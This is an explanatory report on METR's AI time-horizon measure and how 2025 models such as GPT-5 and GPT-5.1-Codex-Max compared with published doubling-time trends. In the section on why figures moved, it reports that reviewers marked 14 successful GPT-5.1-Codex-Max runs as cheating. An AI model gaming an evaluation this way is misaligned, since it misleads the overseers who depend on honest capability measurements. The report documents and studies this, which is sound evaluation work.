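# How the AI models of mid and late 2025 compared with the published time-horizon trend

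## What a time horizon is, and the trend lines published in March 2025

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. It also reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have picked up in 2024. Over the rest of 2025 the large AI companies released new models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and METR measured many of them. Whether a model matched the March trend depends on how METR calculates the horizon and on which of two trend lines is used.

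METR chose human time as its unit because ordinary test scores had become hard to interpret. By early 2025 the leading models beat experts on most exam-style questions, yet they could not complete a substantial project alone. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), attributed this to the length of such projects, because agents seemed to struggle with stringing many steps together more often than they lacked the skill for single steps. Human time also gives very different tasks a common measure, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A score on a single benchmark cannot place a 2019 model and a 2025 model on one scale, because the older model gets nearly everything wrong or the newer one gets nearly everything right.

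### From timed humans to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, describes the full method, which uses 170 tasks assembled from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
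| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine-learning research engineering |
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the right file or completing a word of code |

One of the shortest tasks, from SWAA, is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute HCAST task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading backtester run thirty times faster. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023 and extend the trend back to 2019, since GPT-3 scored zero on everything in the other two sets.

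Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, then made timed attempts at the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. Completion times are roughly log-normal, and the geometric mean predicted model performance better than the ordinary mean. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves. RE-Bench tasks instead all count as eight hours long, and the pass mark for each is the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it.

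Leaving out the failed attempts may make the recorded lengths of long tasks too short, because often fewer than half the humans succeeded and the slower ones may have given up. Kwa and colleagues think this may lead them to understate how fast models improve. They also scored the humans in the same way as the models, and people whom METR paid for up to eight hours of work had a horizon of only about an hour and a half. The researchers consider that figure artificially low, since the pay scheme rewarded guessing quickly or quitting early.

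Next the AI agent attempts the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. In the 2025 paper, each agent made about eight attempts per task; METR now runs six. Each attempt counts as either a success or a failure. The success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR found that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost always on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours.

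To turn this scatter into one number, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve for each agent:

p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

Here t is the human time for the task, and the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model gives each agent two values, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are near-variants of each other, so each task in a family of n is weighted by 1/√n to keep large families from dominating the result.

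With natural logarithms, the formula says that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^β. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, the odds on a four-hour task are 60 to 240, a success rate of 20%. An 80% success rate requires odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. The two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

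### What the 50% means

A model with a two-hour time horizon may succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements current, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and varied from run to run on the rest. Human time is therefore an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between two models' success rates across the suite.

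A model can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR made its announcement, had a horizon of about an hour but completed some tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon in shorthand as the longest task a model can do, before describing the curve correctly.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended, as people often assume. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. Doing many short tasks does not lengthen the horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them among themselves. It uses "long task" to mean one where each step depends on earlier steps, as in debugging a complicated system.

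A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI could take over. The tasks are mostly software work, and all are self-contained and can be scored by a program. Most jobs involve other people and have no such scoring. The people timed on the tasks also start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this using real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One fix took the repository's maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81, and across the issues contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long. The models' success rates on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times and well below what the maintainers' times would predict.

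Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as hidden scoring rules or a changing environment. Each additional kind lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, but success rates rose about as fast over time on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. This suggests that realism affects the level of the trend line more than its slope. The test was limited because no task scored above 8 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

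### The seven-month line and the four-month line

The trend comes from a second, separate fit. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In their statistical review of the method, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress that METR does not use a model's release date to estimate its horizon, so the regular growth is an empirical finding and not an artefact of the estimation method.

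METR fits the trend line only to record-setting models, those whose horizon was the highest measured when they came out. By January 2026, when METR (2026) released an enlarged task suite, it had horizons for 33 models on the original suite and counted 17 of them as state of the art. Using only record-setting models makes sense for a question about the frontier, since cheap or small models reveal little about what the best systems can do. But the line doesn't move when a new model falls short of the record, or during a period when nobody sets one. A slowdown would therefore show up in the gap between new models and the line before it showed up in the fitted slope.

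In March 2025, METR announced a doubling time of around seven months and, more loosely, claimed one to four doublings a year. A later version of the paper, which includes OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That trend line starts with GPT-2, from 2019, which has a horizon of two seconds, and ends with o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes.

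Kwa and colleagues preferred an exponential curve because it fitted the data well, accounting for at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon with only two free parameters. A linear curve, on which the horizon gains the same number of minutes every month, fitted badly, and so did a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity by a finite date. With only a dozen data points, they did not try more flexible curves. The data could not show where a plateau might lie, because a curve that flattens out later looks just like an exponential in its early part. The fit describes past growth, and Kwa and colleagues do not expect the same curve to continue indefinitely. They expect it to bend upwards eventually, because an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, but they also expect limits on computing power to slow its growth.

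The steeper line uses only the models of 2024 and 2025, and shows the time horizon doubling about every four months. Estimates of this doubling time vary. Kwa and colleagues give 143 days for the models of 2024, while METR later estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on the original task suite and 89 on the enlarged one. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from an AI safety research group, estimated around 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. With so few models in each year, the estimate depends heavily on the period chosen.

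In 2025 it was unclear whether the steeper line marked a real change. o3 lay above the long-run line by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006), but the steeper line was fitted to seven frontier models, and Kwa and colleagues stated low confidence in it. They suggested that the faster growth might come from reinforcement learning, which developers began using around 2024 to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. The faster pace should last if this kind of training keeps producing gains, but growth should slow again if it gave only a one-time gain from easy improvements.

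Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the 2024 increase in time horizon, from about 9 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 39 for its o1, fell within that easier range. This may explain some of the steepness of the four-month line, although Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

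Long forecasts depend more on the choice of trend line than on almost anything else. A tenfold error in every horizon would move the forecast date for a given capability by only about two years on the seven-month line, because a factor of ten is a little over three doublings. Switching to the 2024–2025 fit made METR's forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

Over the span of 2025 the lines are much closer together. Start both at one hour, roughly where Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood in February 2025, and go forward nine months, to about the time OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

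- Seven-month line: 60 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 146 minutes, or just under two and a half hours.
- Four-month line: 60 × 2^(9/4) ≈ 285 minutes, or four and three quarter hours.

The steeper line is ahead by a factor of 1.95, up from 1.25 after three months. These figures assume that both lines start at the same point. The fitted lines actually have different levels, but the size of the gap is about right. It is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements, since the upper end of the 95% interval for a single model's horizon is typically more than three times the lower end.

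## The estimates for each model, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 held the record with a time horizon of about an hour and a half. METR estimated horizons for ten notable models released from then to November, using the original suite of 170 tasks. Only xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max raised the record by more than a few minutes.

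Most of these models have two published figures. METR announced its estimates one by one during 2025, often on the social network X. In January 2026 it listed the estimates from its original task suite again, and several were a few minutes higher. The table gives both figures in minutes.

| Model | Released (2025) | Date in METR's log | 50% horizon as announced | 50% horizon in January 2026 list (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
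|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April | 16 April | 92 | 94 (48–165) | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | none | 80 | 86 (44–144) | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | none | 68 | 75 (38–132) | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | June | none | 39 | 40* | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 July | 110 | 109 (48–235) | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 6 August | – | 114 (56–215) | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | 6 August | – | 45* | 7 |
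| GPT-5 | 7 August | 6 August | 137 | 138 (68–281) | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 30 September | 113 | 122 (59–252) | 21 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November | 19 November | – | 58* | 12 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 19 November | 162 | 173 (81–411) | 32 |

*The January list leaves these three models out. Their figures, like all the 80% horizons, are those of METR's online dashboard.

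The release dates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from the models' identifiers, as listed in *PieArena* (2026), a study of AI negotiators. The dates in METR's log are only a rough guide to when a figure became public. METR publishes an estimate only after a model is released, yet its entry for GPT-5 is dated a day before the release. The log has no entry for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August lists all three as recently evaluated. The Opus 4 figure came out at the start of July, almost six weeks after the model, when tdko (2025) passed it on in *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong.

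### Why the figures moved

The announced and listed figures differ by a minute or two for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. For the other four models with both figures, the later figure is 7 to 10% higher. METR does not explain these differences. Its January post explains a separate change in estimates, between the original task suite and the enlarged one.

The cause may be that METR rescored individual runs between its announcements and January, though no source confirms this. Rescoring a handful of runs can change a horizon a lot. METR first estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at about 3 hours 48 minutes, and the figure dropped by about an hour when reviewers marked 14 successful runs as cheating. A fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 cannot be the cause. As METR explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction came after the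 January list and lowered the 50% horizons of recent models.

The drift is tiny compared with the intervals, but it affects comparisons between neighbouring models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved on GPT-5 by 18% on the announced figures and by 25% on the January list.

### Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out about five weeks after o3, and neither had a longer estimated time horizon. On the January list, Opus 4's estimate was 8 minutes shorter than o3's, a small gap given Opus 4's interval of 44 to 144 minutes. At the 80% level, METR put both Opus 4 and o3 at about 20 minutes.

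Gemini 2.5 Pro was much further behind. Google had offered a preview since March, and METR tested the June version. Its horizon was 39 minutes, less than half of o3's and about the same as that of o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. tdko found the result "worse than I expected given how good the model is otherwise". Aaron Staley was less surprised. The model had scored 59.6% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, and he estimated that this score corresponded to a horizon of roughly 50 minutes. He also pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been well ahead of o3 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

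Staley's comparison is consistent with a task suite made up mostly of software work, where skill at maths or conversation matters little. The result is therefore better evidence of how Google's model performed as a coding agent than of Google's general standing. On this measure, the mid-2025 frontier consisted of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### Grok 4's odd profile

Grok 4 set a new record in July with a 50% horizon of 109 minutes, compared with 94 for o3. But its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, shorter than the 21 minutes of both o3 and Opus 4. Its 50% horizon is about 7.3 times its 80% horizon, while the ratio for o3 is 4.5. Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of four to six among earlier models.

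The ratio depends only on β, the slope of the fitted curve, and a flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart. Working backwards from the dashboard figures gives a β of about 0.70 for Grok 4 and 0.92 for o3. The two curves cross at tasks of about one hour, where each model succeeds about 60% of the time:

- On a 10-minute task, the curves predict success 84% of the time for Grok 4 and 89% for o3.
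- On a four-hour task, they predict 37% for Grok 4 and 30% for o3.

Grok 4 appears to have been better at hard tasks and less dependable on easy ones, but the method can produce this pattern from very few failures. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the whole curve has to flatten to fit. That lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

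Something similar may have happened with Grok 4. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* wrote that Grok 4 failed some tasks shorter than a minute and that GPT-5 did not. If those failures flattened the curve, they account for part of Grok 4's 15-minute lead over o3.

Another possibility is that Grok 4's short 80% horizon partly reflects its strength on long tasks. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) pointed out that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks may show a shorter 80% horizon. The published horizons are not enough to determine which effect was larger. Either way, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, and METR's author described it as something of an afterthought, included as a robustness check.

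The fitting error also affected the 80% column. Until March 2026, METR's procedure penalized steep slopes, which METR found had generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models. The table's 80% figures are therefore probably somewhat too low.

### Three models in one August week

METR added Claude Opus 4.1, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 to its log on the same day. Opus 4.1, an update of Opus 4, reached 114 minutes, up from 86. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, reached 45 minutes, between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 80% horizon was only 7 minutes.

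Unlike Grok 4, GPT-5 led the summer's models at both the 50% and 80% success rates. METR announced a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and a commenter in tdko's thread gave the interval as one to four and a half hours. The 80% horizon was about 25 minutes (8 to 65), compared with 20 minutes for o3 and Opus 4. METR had evaluated GPT-5 before its release, as part of an assessment of whether it posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

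Opus 4.1, released just before GPT-5, strictly held the record for a few days. Its estimate on the January list is 114 minutes, five more than Grok 4's, but the intervals are too wide for that difference to be meaningful. GPT-5 then passed both by more than 20 minutes.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released seven weeks after GPT-5 and had a shorter time horizon, estimated at 113 minutes when announced and 122 on the January list. Its 80% horizon was 21 minutes, no longer than o3's in April.

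GPT-5 may be the wrong comparison. In tdko's thread, the user StanislavKrym argued for comparing each company's models with their own predecessors. METR announced a horizon of 68 minutes for Sonnet 4, which belongs to Anthropic's mid-sized line, below Opus. Four months later, Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two thirds longer. OpenAI's horizon rose by about half from o3 to GPT-5, over a slightly shorter period. StanislavKrym also guessed that an Opus model of the same generation would roughly match GPT-5 if Opus kept its usual lead over Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November, was far stronger than that.

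Another user in the thread, faul_sname, suggested that good behaviour might lower Sonnet 4.5's score. In this user's experience, when a request rests on a false assumption, GPT-5 keeps working until it has something resembling success, while Sonnet 4.5 generally stops and asks for clarification. Users may well prefer to be asked, but in METR's tests no one is there to answer, so an agent that stops to ask would probably fail the task. This is one person's impression, and no one has measured the effect, but it is a possible reason why ranking models by time horizon and by users' preference could give different results.

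The thread also shows how easily people confuse time horizon with running time. Anthropic had said that Sonnet 4.5 could keep working on software for 30 hours, and Cole Wyeth took METR's estimate of under two hours as a reason to distrust the company. He granted that Anthropic had not claimed 30 hours of human-equivalent work. A two-hour horizon doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim, but it does suggest that Sonnet 4.5 would get much less done in 30 hours than a professional would.

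### Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the last two models of the period. It had a horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months earlier. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the best-known Chinese model of the spring, had reached 32 minutes. METR ran Kimi K2 Thinking through an outside host, Novita AI.

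*louismegatron's Shortform* argued on the forum that such models could match American ones, and still cost less, if they tried each task more than once. If a model succeeds with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model with a 30% chance would reach 51% with two tries. The independence assumption is the weak point, because METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and no number of retries helps with those. The user also has to recognise which attempt worked, and real work often lacks the automatic scoring that METR uses.

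GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a version of GPT-5.1 that OpenAI tuned for its Codex coding agent. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes (9 to 80). METR got an early version on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the final version, so the main results date from after that notice. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

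METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a mild improvement on GPT-5, and two larger tests, scored by hand, support that description. One was to write a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and the other was to build a text adventure game from a specification. Each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model and an early version of it together made five attempts at each project and failed them all, as GPT-5 had, though one stargazing attempt got notably further. A shortage of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) is unlikely to have held the model back, because METR allowed 32 million per attempt, its highest limit yet, and tokens beyond 5 million helped only modestly.

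### The three records

On the January list, Grok 4's estimate was 16% higher than o3's, GPT-5's was 27% higher than Grok 4's, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 25% higher than GPT-5's. Each of these differences is too small to support much of a conclusion by itself. Errors in the estimates are correlated because the models are tested on the same tasks, so comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the intervals suggest. Even so, METR advised against caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 10 or 20% above the previous best.

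From April to November, the record 50% time horizon rose from 94 minutes to 173, a factor of about 1.8. The record 80% horizon rose from 21 minutes to 32, a factor of about 1.5, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max raised it. Because the fit ties the two horizons together, the slower growth at 80% is weak evidence that reliability lagged behind.

### Models without an estimate

Several prominent products of the period never received a published horizon. METR's log omits o3-pro (June), GPT-5 pro (August), GPT-5-Codex (September), and GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.1 Pro (both November). It also omits Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's more expensive version of Grok 4. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists the releases of GPT-5 pro and GPT-5-Codex.

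Most of these untested models are versions that spend more computation on each problem or versions tuned for coding. Both kinds could plausibly have had longer horizons than the standard models METR tested, so the record in the table is only the highest among measured models. How much higher the true frontier was is unknown. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max benefited only slightly from extra tokens, which suggests a modest difference, but that evidence comes from longer single runs and may not apply to Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several parallel runs.

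METR warns against treating its estimates as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity or for a research question. Each estimate usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR first tunes the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then launches about a thousand runs, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. For open-weight models, it must also find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because most of its tasks are secret.

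## How to work out whether a model was on the line

Checking a model against a trend line takes four steps. Pick an earlier model as the starting point, count the days between the two releases, grow the earlier horizon at the line's doubling time for that many days, and compare the result with the horizon METR measured. As a formula:

predicted horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days ÷ doubling time)

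Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a convenient starting point because it was the leading model when METR published the lines. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025, and METR lists its 50% horizon on the original task suite as 56 minutes (28–94). The calculations here use a doubling time of 212 days for the seven-month line, as in METR's original paper, and 122 days for the four-month line.

Claude Opus 4 came out 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the seven-month line, the horizon should have grown in that time by a factor of 2^(87/212), or 1.33, to 74 minutes. On the four-month line, it should have grown by a factor of 1.64, to 92 minutes. METR measured 86 minutes, which is closer to the four-month prediction.

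The formula can also be rearranged to find the doubling time implied by two measured horizons, which is days × log 2 ÷ log(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon). For Opus 4, this gives 141 days. The table shows both calculations for the main releases of the period, with horizons in minutes.

| Model | Days after 24 February | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
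| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 74 | 92 | 86 | 141 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | 101 | 78 | 99 | 39 | none |
| Grok 4 | 135 | 87 | 121 | 109 | 141 days |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 96 | 142 | 138 | 126 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 217 | 114 | 192 | 122 | 193 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 268 | 134 | 257 | 162–173 | 165–175 days |

Five of the six models are between the two lines. GPT-5 is almost exactly on the four-month line, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven weeks later, is 8 minutes above the seven-month line. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is also nearer the seven-month line, because its time horizon is below 186 minutes, the halfway point between the two lines' predictions when counted in doublings.

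Gemini 2.5 Pro is on neither line. Its horizon was shorter than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than three months older. Dating the model from Google's first preview in late March instead of June lowers the seven-month prediction to about 62 minutes, but its horizon is still well below that.

An error of a week in the release date changes a prediction by only about 2% on the seven-month line and 4% on the four-month line. The doubling time of the steeper line matters much more, because estimates of it vary. GPT-5 should have reached 167 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 334 with the 104-day doubling time that METR's original paper gave for the models of 2024. The predictions are 159 and 308 minutes with the 109 days that METR later fitted to all record-setting models since 2024. GPT-5 falls short of these predictions by 13 to 17%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by nearly half.

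Comparing horizons by ratio assumes that each doubling is an equally large step. That assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch, but every horizon in the table is above 30 minutes, so the ratios are a reasonable guide for these models.

The gap can also be expressed as time. In *AI models are outperforming expectations*, the nonprofit CivAI concluded that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached the time horizon predicted by the seven-month curve one to three months early. If the curve starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same models are roughly two to four months early. Both calculations use the same doubling time, so most of the difference must come from how high the curve starts.

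### A different starting point gives a different verdict

OpenAI released o3, which had a horizon of 94 minutes, on 16 April 2025. GPT-5 followed 113 days later with a horizon of 138 minutes. If the comparison starts from o3, the seven-month line predicts 136 minutes for GPT-5 and the four-month line predicts 179, so GPT-5 matches the seven-month line. It matched the four-month line when the comparison started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The implied doubling time is about 204 days from o3 to GPT-5, compared with about 126 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.

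GPT-5.1-Codex-Max changes position as well:

| Starting point | GPT-5 predicted (7-month, 4-month) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max predicted (7-month, 4-month) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes | 96, 142 | 134, 257 |
| o3, 94 minutes | 136, 179 | 191, 323 |
| GPT-5, 138 minutes | – | 194, 249 |
| *Measured* | *138* | *173* |

A model can only be called "on trend" relative to a stated starting point. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was comfortably above the seven-month line when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but below it when measured from either of OpenAI's two previous record-setting models.

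The cause is that o3 was above both lines. It came out 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the seven-month line predicted 66 minutes and the four-month line 75, and it reached 94. If the starting model is well above the underlying trend, every prediction made from it is too high by the same factor, and later models look disappointing. Starting from a model below the trend has the opposite effect.

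Some of o3's lead may have been measurement error or an advantage specific to METR's set-up. When METR later reran o3 on the original tasks with different evaluation software, the estimate fell from 94 minutes to 78. The difference between the two sets of scores was statistically significant, and METR thought this was probably because the older scaffold suited o3 slightly better. With 78 minutes as o3's estimate, the doubling time implied by GPT-5 would drop from 204 days to 137. The 137-day figure is only an illustration, because METR did not publish a matching rerun of GPT-5, whose estimate might also have changed.

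Longer gaps between models reduce the problem. Overstating the starting horizon by 20% makes the measured growth about a quarter of a doubling too small, which is equivalent to 56 days of growth on the seven-month line. That is half the time between o3 and GPT-5, but a fifth of the time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The calculation is therefore least reliable when it compares each new model with the one immediately before it, as news coverage usually does.

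### How METR's regression differs

METR's regression uses all the record-setting models to set both the slope and the height of the line, which need not pass through any of them. The shortcut uses only the slope from that regression and assumes that the starting model was exactly on the line.

This matters particularly for the seven-month line, because METR noted in the original paper that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both above the long-run trend. A line with the same slope drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore higher than the one METR published in March. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is barely above the line in the first table, would have been further above METR's line.

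METR estimates the uncertainty of the slope by resampling task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, recomputing every model's horizon and refitting the line each time. The original fit gave a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time, or about 19% either way, which is far narrower than the interval for any one model's horizon. A draw with easier tasks raises all the horizons together, so the line moves up but its slope hardly changes. METR therefore has more confidence in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

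The shortcut benefits from the same correlation to some extent. If the task suite makes AI agents in general look more capable than they are, it does so for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the ratio between them stays about the same. But the errors are only partly shared. After allowing for task length, METR found an average correlation of 0.40 between models in how unexpectedly well or badly they did on each task.

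A regression over six years also responds slowly to new data. The record time horizon doubled between 11 and 12 times from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's hour and a half. GPT-5 was about half a doubling above the seven-month prediction in the first table, which is a large gap for a single model but changes the slope of such a long line only slightly. By January 2026, after METR had added the record-setting models of 2025, its long-run doubling time on the original suite was 196 days (162–223), down from 212 in March 2025. For models since 2023 it was 165 days (129–211).

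A refit that includes the new models can show that the pace of 2025 was a little faster than the long-run average, but it's a poor test of whether those models were on the line, because the line was partly fitted to them. A fair comparison uses a line fixed before the models came out. The March slopes meet that condition, but they cannot show whether the steeper slope was a lasting change. METR suggested checking this with a change-point analysis, a statistical test for a break in a trend, if growth kept exceeding the 2019–2023 slope.

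### METR's own verdicts

When METR published its estimates for two of OpenAI's models, it compared them with its trend lines. It judged GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes, to be near the upper edge of its forecasts and consistent with the faster trend. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubling every four months predicts 142 minutes, which supports the same conclusion, but starting from o3 does not.

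In November METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. It found that the result fell between the predictions of the two lines and inside the 95% interval of both. In the first table, the model's 162 to 173 minutes also falls between the two predictions, 134 and 257 minutes.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell inside both intervals, so it contradicted neither trend and could not help to choose between them. Uncertainty in the seven-month slope alone, with doubling times from 171 to 249 days, gives a predicted horizon of 118 to 166 minutes when projecting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's announced estimate of 162 minutes is just inside that range, even though it is about 20% above the central prediction. Only a horizon of an hour and a half or less, or of six hours or more, would have been a clear surprise.

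METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement above GPT-5", which is true of its position on the six-year chart but not of the gap between the two models. The horizon grew 25% in 104 days, which implies a doubling time of about 319 days, slower than the trend's seven months. METR has good reason to prefer the chart, because the difference between the two models' estimated horizons is small compared with the error in each.

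Looking back in January 2026, METR described the rate of increase it had measured over 2025 as consistent with historical trends.

### The selection effect

METR fits its line only to record-setting models, so those models are not a random sample of releases. Some charts go further, such as the one in *The Task Horizon*, where the writer Poleg draws the frontier as the running maximum across 26 models. That curve cannot go down, and a model that falls short of the record does not appear on it.

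Fitting the trend only to record-setting models makes it look better followed than it is. First, this rule excludes every model that falls short of the record, which removes misses below the line but not those above it. Second, a model is more likely to set a record if its estimate happens to be too high, so record-setting estimates tend to be somewhat inflated. When METR moved to its enlarged task suite, it skipped some models because they had been far from the frontier and were unlikely to change the estimated trend. They could not have changed it, because the fit would have excluded them.

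The full list of releases shows how much difference this makes. METR estimated the horizons of eleven models released from May to November, including Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November and METR put at 289 minutes (110–1,268) in its January list. The next table gives each horizon as a percentage of the value each line predicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Record when released? | % of seven-month line | % of four-month line |
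|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | yes | 125 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | yes | 120 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 144 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | yes | 129 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 211 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4 | no | 116 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no | 101 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | no | 50 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120b | no | 47 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 107 | 63 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | no | 45 | 24 |

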